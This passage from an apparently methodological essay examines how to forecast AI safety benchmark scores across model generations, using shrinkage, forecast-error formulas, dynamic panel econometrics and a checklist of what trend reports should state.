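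| The first change repeats after shrinkage for sampling error | 16.4 points |
| Half of the first change repeats | 14.1 points |
| No further change | 12.4 points |
| The average of the first two generations | 12.3 points |

Shrinkage barely improved on the raw trend. The first changes had a standard error of about 2.8 points and varied across series with a standard deviation of 9.1, so the usual formula moves each change only 9% of the way to the average. That makes sense for estimating past change, because the tests were precise enough to show that most of the large changes were real. But a real change need not continue, and only nine of the 20 series moved in the same direction twice.

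These 20 series come from only four model lines, so they are far from independent. Qwen accounts for much of the difference, because two of its scores rose sharply and then fell by more than 20 points. Without Qwen, the typical error is 12.0 points for the raw trend and 11.0 for no change. For Yi alone, the raw trend does better, with an error of 7.5 points against 9.5. The data don't support extrapolating in general, but they can't show that no-change forecasts are always better.

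The audit was also limited to open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues used modified versions of four of the benchmarks, two of which relied on labels derived by simple rules. They did not keep the answers to individual questions, so nobody can calculate paired standard errors. Some newer generations were larger than their predecessors, although the average change was still 7.7 points when model size stayed the same.

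The two studies also tested the same first three Gemma generations and found different patterns. Gemma's score on Fan and colleagues' proxy for refusing the right requests hardly changed between the second and third generations (77.8% to 77.0%), but in Mitra's study, attack success rose by almost 15 points over the same step. A trend on one measure is therefore poor evidence for a trend in safety as a whole.

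### Past change and the next score

A slope describes how a series has changed on average. The next score also depends on the level of the line and on how far the next version happens to lie from it. If an analyst has tested T evenly spaced versions and extends the line one step further, the forecast is

ŷ_{T+1} = ȳ + (T + 1 − t̄)β̂,

and the variance of its error is

(ω² + σ²/n)/T + (T + 1 − t̄)²V_β + ω² + σ²/m.

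Here n is the number of runs for each past version, m is the number planned for the next one, and σ² is the variance of a single run. V_β is the variance of the estimated slope. The first two terms come from uncertainty about the line. The separate ω² is the version-level term, and the last term is the sampling error in the new test. A prediction of the next version's true rate, rather than its measured score, omits the last term.

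In the three-round example, the slope has a standard error of 5.1 points, but the forecast for the fourth version has a standard deviation of 13.1 points. The forecast's 95% interval is therefore about ±26 points, even if ω is known. If other series show that slopes typically vary by only 3 points around a known average, shrinking the slope toward that average reduces the interval to about ±19 points. Even if we knew the line exactly and could run the new version an unlimited number of times, the interval would still be ±10 points, entirely because of ω.

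The same formula explains why a no-change forecast is hard to beat. Its expected squared error is 2(ω² + σ²/n) plus the square of the true slope. With these numbers, extending a line through three rounds gives a smaller expected squared error than the no-change forecast only if the true trend is steeper than about 8 points per version. If the trend is flatter than about 3.4 points per version, the average of all three rounds also beats the no-change forecast.

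Five points may also be too low for ω. If every series in Fan and colleagues' data had a fixed level and its generations varied independently around that level, ω would have to be about 7.5 points to produce changes as large as they found. Their models differed in much more than random variation in training, but most future releases will too.

### What economists know about short series

Economists often have many companies or banks and only a few years of data on each, an arrangement they call a short panel. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, use empirical Bayes to forecast such data. Their basic model is

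Y_it = λ_i + ρY_{i,t−1} + U_it.

The term λ_i sets the level of series i, ρ measures persistence (how much of the last score carries over to the next), and U_it is an unpredictable shock. They estimate ρ from all the series together and shrink the estimate of each λ_i using the distribution of levels across series. They prove that, as the number of series grows, the average error approaches that of an ideal forecaster who knows ρ and the distribution of levels but not the level of any particular series.

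Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports simulations with 1,000 series and three rounds. The next table shows the results for ρ = 0.5. Excess error is how much each forecast's squared error exceeds the ideal forecaster's, as a percentage of the error that comes from not knowing each series' level.

| Forecast | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Shrink each series' level | 3% |
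| Estimate each series' level separately | 36% |
| Give every series the same level | 66% |
| Carry forward part of the latest change | 296% |

Carrying forward part of the latest change did worst here, much as extrapolation did poorly on the AI benchmarks.

Separate estimates were especially misleading for the extreme series. For the 5% of series with the highest latest scores, the separate forecasts typically overshot the next score by 0.56 standard deviations of the random shock, while the shrunken forecasts had almost no bias. This is the winner's curse again, and it affects forecasts for whichever AI model currently looks worst.

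Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by only about 6% over all the series and by about a fifth for the top 5%. These gains were much smaller than the table might suggest because most of the error came from the next shock, which nobody could predict. Liu and colleagues also got considerably better revenue forecasts when they applied the method to several hundred US bank holding companies.

Their results depend on having many series. Even with 1,000 series, a flexible prior had 18% excess error when the levels were close to normal, compared with 5% for a normal prior. They also require the series to be independent after accounting for known predictors. A new training method that spreads through the industry would break that independence by moving many model families together.

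### Why few rounds bias persistence

With few rounds, the standard estimate of ρ has an error that remains however many series are added. *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) derived formulas for this error. The standard method subtracts each series' own average, to remove differences in level, and then compares each score with the one before. As *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models* explains, that average includes the current score, so a chance rise in the current score raises the average and makes the previous score look low by comparison. This creates a spurious negative relationship between successive scores.

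With three versions, the method amounts to comparing each series' second change with its first. Suppose scores vary around a stable level with variance γ, so that scores one version apart have covariance ργ and scores two versions apart have covariance ρ²γ. The covariance of the two changes is

2ργ − ρ²γ − γ = −(1 − ρ)²γ,

and the variance of each change is 2(1 − ρ)γ. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of −(1 − ρ)/2. If the true persistence is 0.5, the estimate is −0.25, even with a million series. The bias is worse if the analyst also fits a separate trend to each series.

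Fan and colleagues' 20 series give a persistence estimate of −0.35, but they provide very little information about the true persistence. A true value of about +0.3 would produce the same estimate, so the negative sign is not good evidence that changes tend to reverse. The standard error would also be about 0.3 even if the 20 series were independent.

Ignoring differences in level causes the opposite error, because a series that always scores high then looks highly persistent. *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* illustrates both biases with employment at 140 British manufacturers from 1976 to 1984. The estimate of ρ is 0.962 if the model assumes that all firms share a level and 0.626 if it allows each firm its own. The true value probably lies between them. One method that avoids both biases in large samples gives 1.233 with a standard error of 0.478, too imprecise to be useful.

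An evaluator with nine model families and three versions can't expect to do better than economists with 140 firms and up to nine years of data. It is safer to calculate forecasts for several plausible values of ρ and show how much the forecasts differ.

### What a trend report must state

A reader needs the following information to judge a trend and any forecast based on it:

- The exact model versions, the test dates, and the prompts, judge, software and reasoning settings for each round.
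- The behaviour and what counts as a failure. Gemma 3's rate in Mitra's study was 33.7% for harmful answers but 68.7% for all answers that weren't refusals.
- Whether the change refers to the fixed test, to similar situations or to the developer's training method.
- The number of series, rounds, runs and independent items, and how the evaluator chose the series to highlight.
- The raw and shrunken estimates with their intervals, the prior, and the results for other plausible values of τ.
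- The number of false changes when the evaluator reran unchanged models, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect. A finding of no change should come with a limit on how large a change is still possible.
- The value of ω and where it came from, even if it is only an assumption.
- Any series or model family whose removal would change the conclusion.
- For a forecast, an interval that includes the version-level term, and the method's past errors alongside those of a no-change forecast.
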